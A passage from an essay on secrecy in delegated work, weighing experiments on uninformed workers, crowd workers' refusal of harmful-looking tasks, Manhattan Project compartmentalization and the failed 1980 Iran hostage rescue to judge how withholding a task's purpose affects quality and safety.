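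This is good evidence for Parnas's view that people can work well without seeing the whole, provided that they know exactly what their own part connects to. It suggests that a principal does more damage by withholding facts that would reveal the purpose than by withholding the purpose itself. In this experiment, students could have those facts without learning the purpose because none of them could recognise a fictional weapon from a diagram with neutral labels. A specialist could often recognise a real one from its diagram, as Bill Weir did from the dimensions of two steel tubes.

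The students also had a light that showed when they had succeeded, which made it easier to make up for what they hadn't been told. In a second experiment by Kieras and Bovair, five people without the diagram pressed buttons until something worked. They tried an average of 23 actions per fault in the first round but only 8 by the third, about as few as the five people who had the diagram. The analyst collecting office rents had no such light, and a machine shop that makes forty housings from the wrong steel has no chance to try again.

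### Ten minutes with a stranger's notes

Workers can know the purpose of a job without knowing its history. In the autumn of 2018 the research organisation Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. A typical puzzle is to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes to read the puzzle and the notes and code so far, add something, and hand over to a stranger.

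The volunteers started 40 puzzles, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. Ought expected one of its players, working alone, to take between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 puzzles. The comparison is rough, because Ought did not time people working alone on the same puzzles. The volunteers were also new to working in relay and might have improved. They divided their time among so many puzzles that 15 of them never had more than five people work on them in a row.

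In the most instructive failure, a chain of 41 programmers made substantial progress on a puzzle over nearly seven hours but got no answer, probably because one line of code wrongly marked the first digit of a number as absent. Every programmer had been given the true purpose and had every reason to look for mistakes, but ten minutes each was too short to understand the code well enough to doubt that line. A principal who replaces workers often, or doesn't let them talk to their predecessors, can expect them to miss errors in the same way.

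The same trials also offer some encouragement to a principal who divides work well. One volunteer recalled needing the full ten minutes just to read ten pages of notes. The volunteer made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Microtask programming, described in Aghayi and LaToza's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, is meant to make every step this self-contained. A developer receives a short description of what one function is for, along with partly finished code, and adds one piece of behaviour. One hope is that newcomers can start contributing sooner. But as with Parnas's interfaces, somebody who understands the problem has to divide it up first.

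### Officers who know the purpose

Stating the purpose openly doesn't ensure that people act on it. American commanders include in their orders a statement of *intent*, a short account of what the operation is supposed to achieve, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan breaks down. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck tested how well this works when there are gaps in the specification, since no order can cover everything that might happen in a battle.

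Four battalion commanders each wrote full orders for a defensive operation, including their intent, and gave them to their four company commanders. The company commanders had a week to write their own orders and then briefed them back. Shattuck then presented each company commander with two surprises. In one, the company could not carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already said what they would expect in each case, and they judged their subordinates' answers.

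Battalion commanders accepted the answer as a match in 17 of the 32 cases (53%), which Shattuck thought was generous. Three of the matches were luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander felt that the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, the figure is 34%. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not seem to do better.

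Company commanders who chose well had looked back at the intent statement and said they would coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who chose badly generally hadn't consulted the statement, and some stuck to their assigned task even when events nearby threatened the whole operation. Abler officers may have been more likely to consult the statement, so this pattern doesn't show that reading it led to better choices. Some commanders also failed for reasons unrelated to purpose, such as proposing a move they had no time to make.

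All sixteen company commanders received the intent, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without it. It does suggest that openness is less effective than it looked in the invented examples. If trained officers with a week to study their orders do what their commander would want only a third to a half of the time, secrecy can do less harm than those examples implied.

Part of the trouble may be how people state a purpose. A brigade commander on exercise in California wrote a long intent statement that consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander asked what his unit should do, the brigade commander pointed to one task and said that if the battalion got it wrong, another force would not be able to get through. That answer was probably more useful than the whole written statement, but a covert principal would have to leave out that kind of explanation.

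### Requests that look harmful

The case for secrecy in the ten-step example depended on workers objecting if they knew the truth. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), measured how many crowd workers object when a small, cheap task appears to harm someone. They hired 1,140 people on Mechanical Turk. When the request was ordinary, 73.8% completed it. The share was 62.1% when the request involved passing on information that looked harmless, a difference that could be chance, and 32.8% when the information looked private.

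So more than half of the people who would normally have finished the job stopped when it looked harmful. A principal with such a job would gain something by concealing the harm, but for a task this small they could also hire two or three times as many people. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015), in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, found that higher pay raised the share who complied from about a third to about two thirds, which suggests that many of those who refused would have done the job for more money.

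These shares count refusals and don't measure how many people would have reported the task. The principal can replace a worker who refuses, but a report can end the whole project. The crowd-work figures neither support nor undermine the 20% reporting rate in the ten-step example, but they show that workers who see the harm and carry on are common enough to matter. People earning a few cents for an anonymous task may also behave differently from people whose names are on their work.

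### Short jobs and harmless lies

Most of these tasks lasted minutes or hours. That is long enough to measure whether someone clicks on the right pixel, but too short for suspicion to build up, as it does in some money mules, or to reveal faults that appear only in use, like the corrosion in the pump housings.

Mistakes also had little consequence for the workers or the people who hired them. No real battle was at stake in Shattuck's study, and pressing a wrong button on the control panel wasted only a second or two. High stakes might make uninformed workers more careful or might make them stop and demand an explanation, but these experiments can't show which. Richard Feynman's computing group at Los Alamos, which learned partway through the war what its calculations were for, offers better evidence on that question, though it had no control group.

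The experimenters also knew where every cell was and which procedure would make the light flash, so they could count every error, including those that a principal would have missed. A figure such as 67% correct therefore measures how often uninformed people go wrong, but not how many of their mistakes would have looked fine on delivery. The ten-step example suggests that this second number matters just as much.

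The biggest gap is that neither experiment tested a cover story that called for different work from the true purpose, as the directors' story to the analyst did. The crowd workers who thought they were helping cancer researchers believed a false purpose, but it required the same work as the true one. The starship was a fiction that matched the wiring, and presumably no student believed it. To measure the damage from a misleading cover story, an experimenter would need to give skilled people a job with real choices in it and tell some of them the true purpose, some nothing and some a plausible lie that called for different choices.

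## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Borpujari's *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (2021) puts its total workforce at over 600,000 people. They enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico. On a few occasions, somebody told a group the purpose of its work partway through, or people who knew the purpose did the same job as people who didn't. These cases are closer to real covert delegation than an hour spent marking cells, but they weren't designed as experiments, so other changes may explain part of each result.

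### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the project from September 1942. His version of need-to-know was that everyone should understand their own part in the effort thoroughly, but no more. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025) reprints the passage from his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) in which he describes this rule.

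Groves compartmentalized the project for security and efficiency. A worker who knew one piece of a secret could give away only that piece. Groves also thought people got more done when they stuck to their own tasks, and he wanted scientists to remember that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. If he was right about efficiency, secrecy can improve some work instead of damaging it.

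According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the civilian committee in charge of early uranium research had to follow a policy of strict compartmentalization in 1940, before Groves took over. The Army later enforced the policy on a much larger scale. Every worker signed a pledge of silence, and coloured badges showed how much each person was allowed to know. Machine operators and construction workers wore red or blue, while the leading physicists and officers, who knew that the project was making a bomb, wore white. People with the same colour of badge also kept secrets from each other.

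Groves relaxed the rule when it would have slowed work on the bomb. While the chemical company du Pont was deciding whether to take on the plutonium plants, eight of its key employees visited the project's Chicago laboratory and received all the available data. The Sterling Lumber Company, which supplied wood for a reactor, learned only how much wood the scientists wanted and that the order was urgent government business. Du Pont would have to make many design decisions that depended on the physics, while Sterling only had to deliver the right amount of wood.

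The largest exception was Los Alamos. Research on the bomb had been scattered among universities. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer blamed the separate studies for "waste and frustration and error" and argued for a single laboratory where people could talk freely. Groves agreed and made him its director. Every scientist with a white badge received a written summary of what was known about bomb design and could attend a weekly meeting on everyone's research.

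This openness did not extend beyond the laboratory. Censors read the scientists' mail, and the Army tried to keep information at Los Alamos from reaching the other sites. The openness also excluded many residents. The officer who commanded the laboratory's technically trained soldiers did not know what the laboratory was for, and he loudly called the scientists draft dodgers.

### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

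The staff at Oak Ridge had to measure how much of their uranium was uranium-235, the rare form that can fuel a bomb. Los Alamos sent them written instructions, but the measurements kept coming out wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see what they were doing, and the Army refused at first but then gave in. The physicist Richard Feynman told the story some thirty years later in his talk *Los Alamos From Below*.

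As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and asked why not. Segrè asked whether it wouldn't explode.

When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. With enough uranium in one place, this becomes a chain reaction. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed (about 20 kilograms, as Feynman remembered it) and concluded that there was no danger because the plant would never hold that much purified material. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so uranium dissolved in water needs perhaps a hundredth as much to start a chain reaction. Feynman spoke of the plant blowing up, but a burst of radiation that killed the people nearby was more likely.

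Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb would work, and the people under them did not know that the material was uranium. The officers who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know did not know about slow neutrons themselves, so they did not realise that they were trading the staff's safety for secrecy. The people who would have recognised the danger immediately worked in New Mexico, and the rules kept them from visiting. Segrè noticed the tank only because he had come about the measurements. According to Feynman, the Army's first reaction was that it should never have let any information in, because the staff were now upset.

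Oppenheimer asked Segrè to note every place where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely accumulate in solutions and in boxes of dry powder. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge with the results and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had seen a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so two stacks that were safe separately might not be safe together.

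The remedies were simple. The staff had to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell them what to do without explaining why. Feynman replied that they could not follow the rules without understanding how it all worked. Using words Oppenheimer had given him, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood this. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain.

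The staff then set up their own groups to do the calculations and started to redesign the plant. When Feynman returned a few months later, the new design was meant to prevent uranium from building up if any single valve stuck. He could not read the blueprints. Hoping to find out whether a small crossed square meant a valve or a window, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him that he was right and they had missed one.

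People who knew the reason for a rule still broke it, and the mistake was caught by luck. But once Feynman pointed at the valve, they saw within moments why it mattered, which they could not have done before his first visit.

Feynman may have overstated how badly people follow rules they don't understand. In Kieras and Bovair's control-panel experiment, people who had learned procedures by rote got about two thirds of them right. That rate would be far too low for handling uranium, but frequent inspections might have raised it. The redesign is better evidence for his view, because engineers could not have used rules written for the old building to work out where uranium would collect in one that did not exist yet. The colonel could perhaps have kept the physics secret from the workers who moved the boxes, but the people who decided where the boxes and pipes would go needed to know it.

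The story comes from one man's memory, and he is its hero. But its central point is that the Army had left the plant's staff unaware of a danger that the Army did not understand either. That point does little to flatter him and does not depend on the comic details.

### The punched-card group

Feynman also led the best-known attempt to improve work by revealing its purpose. To design the plutonium bomb, Los Alamos had to calculate how a shock wave from conventional explosives would squeeze a metal core. It did this with IBM accounting machines. Operators fed decks of punched cards through the machines in rounds of about a dozen steps, and each round moved the simulated shock wave forward by a tiny interval of time. One calculation, called a problem, took many rounds.

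About 20 people ran the machines in shifts, 24 hours a day, six days a week. Most were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, whose average score on the Army's aptitude test was the highest of any unit. They punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. In Feynman's account, they finished three problems in nine months. He then got permission to give them a lecture on what they were doing, and they finished nine in the next three months.

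He called it a complete transformation. The operators worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs. They also now knew that higher pressure in the results meant the bomb would release more energy.

The laboratory's records suggest a smaller speedup after the lecture than the ninefold increase implied by Feynman's figures. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, which is nearly one a month. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, agrees that the early rate was below one a month and finds twelve problems finished from April to July 1945. Feynman was right about the later rate of three a month, but the earlier rate was probably more than twice what he remembered. The group became about three and a half times as fast, and other things besides the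 lecture had changed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 1944 | The machines arrive and the first problem starts |
| November 1944 | The group starts using faster multipliers, two of which can also divide |
| January 1945 | Feynman replaces Stanley Frankel as the machines' overseer |
| March 1945 | The group finishes no problems |
| April 1945 | Feynman probably gives his lecture; he also becomes acting head of the group |
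| April to July 1945 | The group finishes twelve problems, running up to three at a time |

The new multipliers saved a lot of handling. Before they arrived, an operator who needed to divide had to match each card with a table of reciprocals and then multiply. But the group finished nothing in March, when it had already been using the faster machines for four months, so the machines alone cannot explain the sudden rise.

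Frankel's removal must have helped too. He had become so absorbed in the machines that he neglected to supervise anyone, and spent his time making one print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. Lewis adds that Frankel got on badly with the soldiers, while Feynman got on well with them. The benefit of a better supervisor could easily take a few months to show up in the number of problems finished. Feynman also became acting head in April, because the group's leader had broken his leg skiing, and the lecture may have been in the same month.

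The date of the lecture is uncertain. Archer places it "probably in April 1945", after the month with no finished problems. If Archer dated the lecture partly by when output rose, the timing of the rise is not independent evidence that the lecture caused it. The nine months in Feynman's own account, counted from the arrival of the machines, end in January, when he took over.

According to Archer, much of the gain came from running several problems at once. With only one deck, most of the machines stood idle. The operators gave each problem cards of a different colour and sent the decks around one behind another. Running three problems instead of one could at most triple the output, and a tripling would account for nearly all of the improvement in the records. Running problems together did not make any single problem finish sooner. Feynman had to explain this to a colleague who wanted an urgent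 result and had divided the number of finished problems by the number of weeks.

Lewis notes that the operators came up with the coloured decks themselves, so part of the lecture's effect may have come through this invention. But anyone in the room could see idle machines without knowing about the bomb. The lecture may have given the operators a reason to care, or Feynman may have been the first supervisor who let them change things.

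Another of their ideas probably did depend on understanding the numbers. Shortly before the first bomb test, they had a few weeks to calculate how the final design would behave. Previously, they had repeated a stretch of work whenever they found a mistake. Then they noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next round, and those cards' neighbours in the round after that. They took out about ten cards around the mistake and ran this small deck quickly to correct it, while the full deck of fifty kept moving. Someone who knows that neighbouring cards describe neighbouring parts of an explosion can see why errors spread this way and why the distant cards are still good.

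By then, the deadline was pushing everyone to work harder. If Lewis's and Archer's counts cover the same kinds of problem, the group finished only five in the other eight months of 1945, even though the operators still knew what the numbers meant when the war ended. Some of the drop must have happened because people left and the results were no longer needed, but the drop still suggests that urgency accounted for some of the spring increase.

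The lecture probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from it. It also combined two things that a covert principal would want to separate. The operators learned that they were helping to win the war, which gave them a reason to work at night, and they learned what a pressure was, which helped them recognise a wrong one. A cover story about some other weapon might have provided both the motivation and the understanding.

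A second computing group worked one floor above, and the laboratory never told its members the purpose of their work. They were mostly women and used mechanical desk calculators. Some were married to project scientists and may have known more than they were officially told. Their supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke each problem into single operations and wrote out where every number came from and how many decimal places to keep. The group did important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked them at intermediate points. In a race with the IBM machines in April 1944, the group kept up for two days before the women tired.

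Frankel's instructions left her staff almost nothing to guess, and doing the work twice caught mistakes they might have missed because they didn't know what it was for. But as with Parnas's interfaces, someone who understood the whole problem had to write the instructions, and the women had little chance to invent a better method.

### The calutron operators

At Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, workers who did not know what they were making ran the uranium-separating machines, called *calutrons*, better than scientists who knew. A calutron shot a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two landed in different collectors. Operators had to make constant small adjustments to keep the beam strong and steady.

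Almost 5,000 people learned to run and maintain the calutrons without learning their purpose. Many operators were young women from the area who had recently left high school. They sat at control panels, turned knobs to keep the dial needles within set limits, and called a supervisor if something unusual happened.

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who administered the project under Groves, compared production figures and told Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the calutron, that these operators were producing more with the machines than Lawrence's scientists. According to Nichols's memoir, *The Road to Trinity* (1987), the two men agreed to a production race, and Lawrence's side lost. Nichols thought the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of a needle, while the operators just corrected it.

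This is what Groves meant about people sticking to their own tasks. But the race didn't include operators who knew the purpose and lacked scientific training. The scientists differed from their opponents in education, habits and interest in the machinery, as well as in what they knew about the bomb. Perhaps a high school graduate who knew about the bomb would have watched the dials just as carefully. The race shows that not knowing the purpose did no harm to the operators' work on this job, but it doesn't show that it helped.

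The scientists had also run the machines first to get rid of faults. At that stage, an odd needle movement might have been a fault worth spending an afternoon investigating. By the time the operators took over, the scientists had probably found most of what a curious operator could have discovered. The plant could use uninformed operators because informed people had spent months learning what the operators would need to do.

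The job suited secrecy mainly because of the dials. They showed the operators immediately whether they were doing well, and a good reading served the true purpose as well as the stated one. An operator could make the same adjustment thousands of times and learn from each attempt. If a reading was strange, somebody nearby could interpret it, so she did not have to. By contrast, the people wheeling the tank of uranium solution at Oak Ridge had no dial to warn them that it might kill them.

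Mary Anne Bufard's laundry job had the same advantage. She held freshly washed uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She later said the work made no sense to her. The instrument was presumably detecting radioactive contamination, but she could reject the right uniforms without knowing that. Nothing in Borpujari's account suggests that she did the job badly.

The comparison is less favourable to secrecy when we judge the whole process as well as one machine's output. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that the magnetic method took a quarter of the project's budget and was the most expensive way to enrich uranium by a given amount. A calutron operator could raise her machine's output, but she had no way to ask whether calutrons should have been used for that part of the enrichment.

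### The cost to the whole project

Some scientists believed that compartmentalization had seriously delayed the bomb. Edward Condon, a physicist who helped run Los Alamos, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks. In his letter to Oppenheimer, he complained that the security policy was depressing and that isolating the laboratory from the rest of the project would make a hard job much harder. Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told Congress after the war that the policy had slowed the work by preventing people from combining what they knew.

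Szilard accepted some secrecy. In 1939 and 1940 he had pressed fellow physicists to stop publishing on uranium, but he wanted a list of trustworthy people who could discuss everything among themselves. Even this informal system had trouble. Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on using ordinary uranium as a route to plutonium, but that summer two others, whom nobody had told to keep quiet, published similar ideas they had been working on separately.

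The handling of the British reports of 1941 is one of the better examples of what Szilard complained about. For two years, American scientists had not considered a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that would work. A British committee had worked this out and sent its findings to Washington, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, put the reports in his safe and did not show them to the other members. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why nothing had happened. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to secrecy and how much to Briggs, whom Oliphant found unimpressive, but a more open programme would not have depended on one man to share the findings.

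The Army was also slow to adopt thermal diffusion, a method for enriching uranium with heat that the physicist Philip Abelson was working on for the Navy. The Army's project refused to share its progress with Abelson, but he heard that its methods were in trouble and sent word of his results to Los Alamos through a man he met in the balcony of a Washington cinema. The Army eventually used thermal diffusion for the first part of the enrichment and fed the product into its other plants. Groves later said that failing to see this possibility sooner was one of his greatest regrets of the operation.

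More openness might have brought the methods together earlier, since the Navy and the Army each had part of the solution. But secrecy was not the only obstacle. As Ord explains, thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb, so anyone looking for a single complete method had a good reason to pass over it. People on the project realised only very late that different methods worked best at different stages and could be used in sequence, and even those in the Army's project who knew about several methods had missed this.

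The historian Stanley Goldberg came to think that accounts like Szilard's had made Groves look worse than he was. According to the Library of Congress, Goldberg had relied on earlier histories that made Groves seem a bumbler obsessed with procedure, but later decided that the general "was a genius at putting large organizations together". Groves had previously overseen Army construction worth $600 million a month, including the Pentagon. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) argues that Groves understood a point the popular histories had neglected, that the scientists' work was crucial but was one of many critical parts of the project.

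If so, the loudest complaints came from the people whom compartmentalization hurt most. A physicist looking for a new idea can't know in advance which facts will help, so almost any restriction may hinder the work. A pipefitter with a good drawing loses much less. The scientists also wrote many of the best-known memoirs, while workers like the pipefitter rarely did. But a pipefitter might never have discovered that the drawing was wrong, so the lack of complaints from such workers doesn't prove that secrecy did little harm to their work.

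The project's success is weak evidence that Groves's rule was efficient. At its peak the project employed about a thousandth of the American population, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in the three before. It pursued several enrichment methods and two types of bomb at once, so that one failure would not end the project. This spending could cover many mistakes that better-informed workers might have avoided. A principal with less money would have had to choose one method, and a misunderstanding could then have ruined the whole effort.

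The project's secrecy was also less complete than its reputation suggests. Aftergood (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, cites a declassified official history reporting that security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onward. They also took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for classified material. Some cases were trivial, such as a series of alarming sermons about uranium-235, which investigators traced to a Chicago Bible college's pamphlet that they judged harmless. Most of the leaks that security agents uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance.

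These cases come to about 5,000 per million people a year, based on two years and a peak workforce of roughly 140,000. That is more than a thousand times the lowest leak rate that Grimes estimated from real secrets. The two figures measure different things, since Grimes treated one leak as enough to expose a secret and many of the wartime cases revealed almost nothing. That difference is the best argument for Groves's rule as a security measure, because people who knew one small part could talk often without giving away the bomb.

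The rule could not protect information that scientists at Los Alamos shared freely with each other. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. Feynman once borrowed Fuchs's car and learned only later that Fuchs had used it to carry secrets to Santa Fe. Oppenheimer's exception improved the scientists' work, but it also gave a single spy access to far more information than any calutron operator had.

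### What the workers did know

Most of these workers knew they were serving the American war effort, and they generally trusted the government and wanted it to win. The project is therefore a case of partial concealment by a trusted principal. It offers little evidence about people who do not know who they are working for, or who would be horrified to find out.

Recruiters used this trust. They told scientists that the job was secret military work that could help end the war, but often did not say where it was or what it would produce. John Manley, who recruited for Los Alamos before he had seen it, found that most people agreed anyway, out of patriotism, loyalty or a taste for adventure. Groves likewise told du Pont's board that success would shorten the war and save tens of thousands of American lives, without telling the directors what the company would make.

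Borpujari calls this "open secrecy", meaning that people know a secret exists and why it matters, but not what it is. In his view, it created groups between those who knew everything and those who knew nothing, and gave them some of the motivation of insiders without the most dangerous facts. His later article, *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that the project sometimes released background information when secrecy was hindering the work. Gustafsson writes in *How covert innovation can work in practice* that outsiders could do their part if they received enough technical context.

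Feynman's visit to Oak Ridge fits this description well, because he explained neutrons without revealing the design of the bomb. But Borpujari studied one project that succeeded, so he cannot show how often the arrangement fails. The arrangement also needs a supervisor who knows which background facts will help, and nobody at Oak Ridge knew which facts those were until Segrè happened to walk past a tank.

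Partial information can also protect a secret by suggesting the wrong answer. The physicist Richard Tolman discussed the requirements for a special gun with Joseph Hirschfelder, a ballistics expert, without saying what it was for. The gun was part of a bomb design. Hirschfelder thought it resembled a British device for breaking through the concrete that sheltered German submarines, and did not connect it with atomic energy. Bill Weir's list of possible uses for Iraq's steel tubes included the true one, but the tubes' maker was already suspicious of the order. Hirschfelder already had a plausible explanation and no reason to doubt Tolman.

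Telling people the purpose could even help recruit them. When the physicist Robert Wilson invited Feynman to join the early work at Princeton, he revealed the secret at once because he expected it to persuade Feynman. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis. About three minutes later he began thinking about what would happen if Hitler got the bomb first, and by four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk and was doing calculations for the project.

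Not everyone would have reacted like that. Mary Lowe Michel, a typist at one of the uranium plants, learned what she had been working on when the news of Hiroshima broke. While people danced in the streets, she sat in her dormitory room and cried, troubled that she had played even a very small part. Nobody knows how many of her colleagues would have left, or talked, if they had found out a year earlier.

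## Official inquiries into secret operations that failed

Much of the evidence about secrecy in the Manhattan Project comes from memoirs. Official investigators can often get better evidence, because they can read the plans and question the participants soon afterwards. In the 1980s, they examined two American operations, an attempt to rescue hostages from Iran and a shipment of missiles to the same country. In both, secrecy had kept people from catching mistakes.

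### The rescue plan

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took more than 50 Americans hostage. The US military soon began planning a rescue. *Operation Eagle Claw* (Radvanyi, 2002) describes the final plan, which would have taken two nights. On the first night, six C-130 transport planes would carry soldiers and fuel from an island off Oman to a strip of Iranian desert code-named Desert One. Eight helicopters would fly there from an aircraft carrier, refuel and take the soldiers to a hiding place near Tehran. The soldiers would storm the embassy on the second night.

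The mission ended at Desert One on the night of 24 April 1980, because only five helicopters were fit to continue and the commanders had decided beforehand that they needed six. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130 and eight men died.

Six senior officers who had taken no part in the operation then reviewed it. Their *Rescue Mission Report* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) is better known as the Holloway report, after their chairman, Admiral James Holloway. The officers could question anyone in the Department of Defense. They examined 23 issues and judged 11 to be major.

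The men on this mission served their own government and had every reason to want it to succeed. Secrecy mainly hid the rest of the project from them, because the commanders gave each unit only the parts of the plan that they considered essential for its task. The commanders also said very little at first to most of the outside intelligence officers who were helping them. The officers who worked on the requests regularly guessed what the operation was anyway, and some felt that they would have been more useful early on if they had been told.

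The transport and helicopter crews had little chance to learn from each other. They did not always meet before and after joint exercises, and some C-130 crews flew straight home and sent in their comments instead. Holloway's group concluded that rigid compartmentalization had slowed the early training, and that all the unit leaders should have known the whole plan by the final stages.

The whole Desert One force never rehearsed together. The last test of the plan used two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, in darkness and the noise of dozens of engines, some helicopter pilots did not recognise the men giving them orders. They had to question an order to abandon their aircraft because they did not know who had the authority to give it. The investigators did not think this confusion changed the outcome, but they expected that a full rehearsal would have exposed it.

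### Planners who checked their own work

Early on, the planners considered having a few people with special operations experience review the plan as it developed. They decided against it because they thought the harm from a leak would outweigh what might be only a minor improvement to the plan. They reviewed their own work instead, though they tested parts of it in exercises.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, heard the plan three times. To preserve secrecy, they did without the staff who would normally have examined it. As far as Holloway's group knew, nobody issued a complete written plan before the mission, so the chiefs had none to study in their own offices. William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, recalled in *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* that while watching one Sunday briefing, he wondered how the chiefs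 could know what they pretended to know about whether the plan would work.

An independent reviewer has to see how all the parts fit together, so compartmentalization rules out independent review unless the principal makes an exception. The exception can be small, since Holloway's group had in mind only "several additional individuals".

Five more people would have added less than 0.1% to the chance of a leak over six months, even at the highest leak rate Grimes estimated. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than ten times too low for the added risk to reach 1%. The planners may well have overestimated the danger of adding five reviewers. They were right that nobody could say in advance how much a review would improve the plan, though Holloway's group thought reviewers might have raised several of the problems the group later found.

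### Dust on the route

Dust clouds over the Iranian desert can be too thick for a pilot to see through. By December 1979, the task force had information about them from a 1970 intelligence survey, and the plan's weather annex eventually included a table of how often they occurred in each place and month. The helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about the dust, and the C-130 pilots did not know about it either.

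Pilots usually talk to their forecasters directly, but the task force kept the two apart to protect the secret. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites, in effect acting as a cutout between colleagues. The pilots' questions never reached the forecasters, and the pilots could not ask about a danger they had never heard of. Benson (2007), in *Weather and the Wreckage at Desert-One*, adds that the task force's weather officer, Captain Donald Buchanan, asked to brief the units on recognising dust storms, but the task force turned him down.

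A briefing would not have told the pilots that there would be dust that night. Satellites could not easily detect it, least of all in the dark, and fewer than a dozen weather observations a day were coming out of Iran. Buchanan, who forecast mostly clear skies, later led a review that concluded nobody could have forecast the dust reliably. He had an interest in that conclusion, but the shortage of data was real. The task force's secrecy left the pilots unprepared for dust, though it was not why the forecasters missed it.

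The helicopter pilots then missed a second chance to learn about the dust, because no warning reached them from the faster C-130s, which met it first. According to Benson, Colonel James Kyle, aboard the leading C-130, thought about warning the helicopters but did not want to break radio silence over what seemed a minor problem. He stayed silent when his plane met a second, much larger cloud, although he could have sent a prearranged code word. Radvanyi, however, writes that the C-130 crews tried to warn the helicopters but could not reach them.

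The helicopter crews had agreed to take silence to mean that all was well. When their leader flew into dust, he landed and described it to the mission commander over a special radio that the other crews could not hear. The commander told him to continue. By then the formation had broken up, and the leader did not know whether the others were ahead of him or had turned back.

### From eight helicopters to five

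The helicopters dropped out one at a time, for different reasons.

| Helicopter | What happened | Helicopters left |
|---|---|---|
| No. 6 | A warning of possible rotor-blade failure; the crew landed and abandoned it | 7 |
| No. 5 | Several flight instruments failed in the dust; the pilot returned to the carrier | 6 |
| No. 2 | A hydraulic pump failed; the crew could not repair it at Desert One | 5 |

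The warning on No. 6 meant that a blade had lost gas pressure, which could come from a crack but also from a leaking valve or seal. Helicopters of this model had flown 38,216 hours without a crack in the part concerned. Radvanyi explains that the crew were Marines flying a Navy helicopter. In the Marines' own helicopters this warning meant landing immediately, and nobody had told the crew that the Navy's had a newer warning system and could keep flying.

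The main cause here was probably haste. The military had assembled a temporary unit of pilots and aircraft from different services, without the staff of an established squadron. The same warning had ended a training flight, and Holloway's group thought that such a staff might have investigated it. But according to Radvanyi, the planners had set up a temporary organisation because they wanted extreme secrecy, so secrecy may also have contributed.

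The clearest harm from secrecy was to helicopter No. 5, which turned back about 25 minutes before it would have left the dust. Its pilot later said that he would probably have continued if he had known that the weather was clear at Desert One, which the crew of the leading C-130 did know. The investigators concluded in their report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that one more working helicopter would have let the mission proceed. It is not certain that the pilot would have flown on, because he had lost his instruments and, when he gave his answer, he already knew how much his return had mattered.

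The pilot may also have been misled by an unchecked report about Iranian radar that contradicted the intelligence analysts' conclusions. The report had gone straight to the helicopter crews, although an accurate table about dust had not reached them. Holloway's group thought that uncertainty about radar had played a part in the pilot's decision.

Sharing more information would not have saved No. 2. Fluid leaked through a cracked nut and ruined the pump. Even with a spare pump, the crew could not have finished the repair and the next leg of the flight before daylight.

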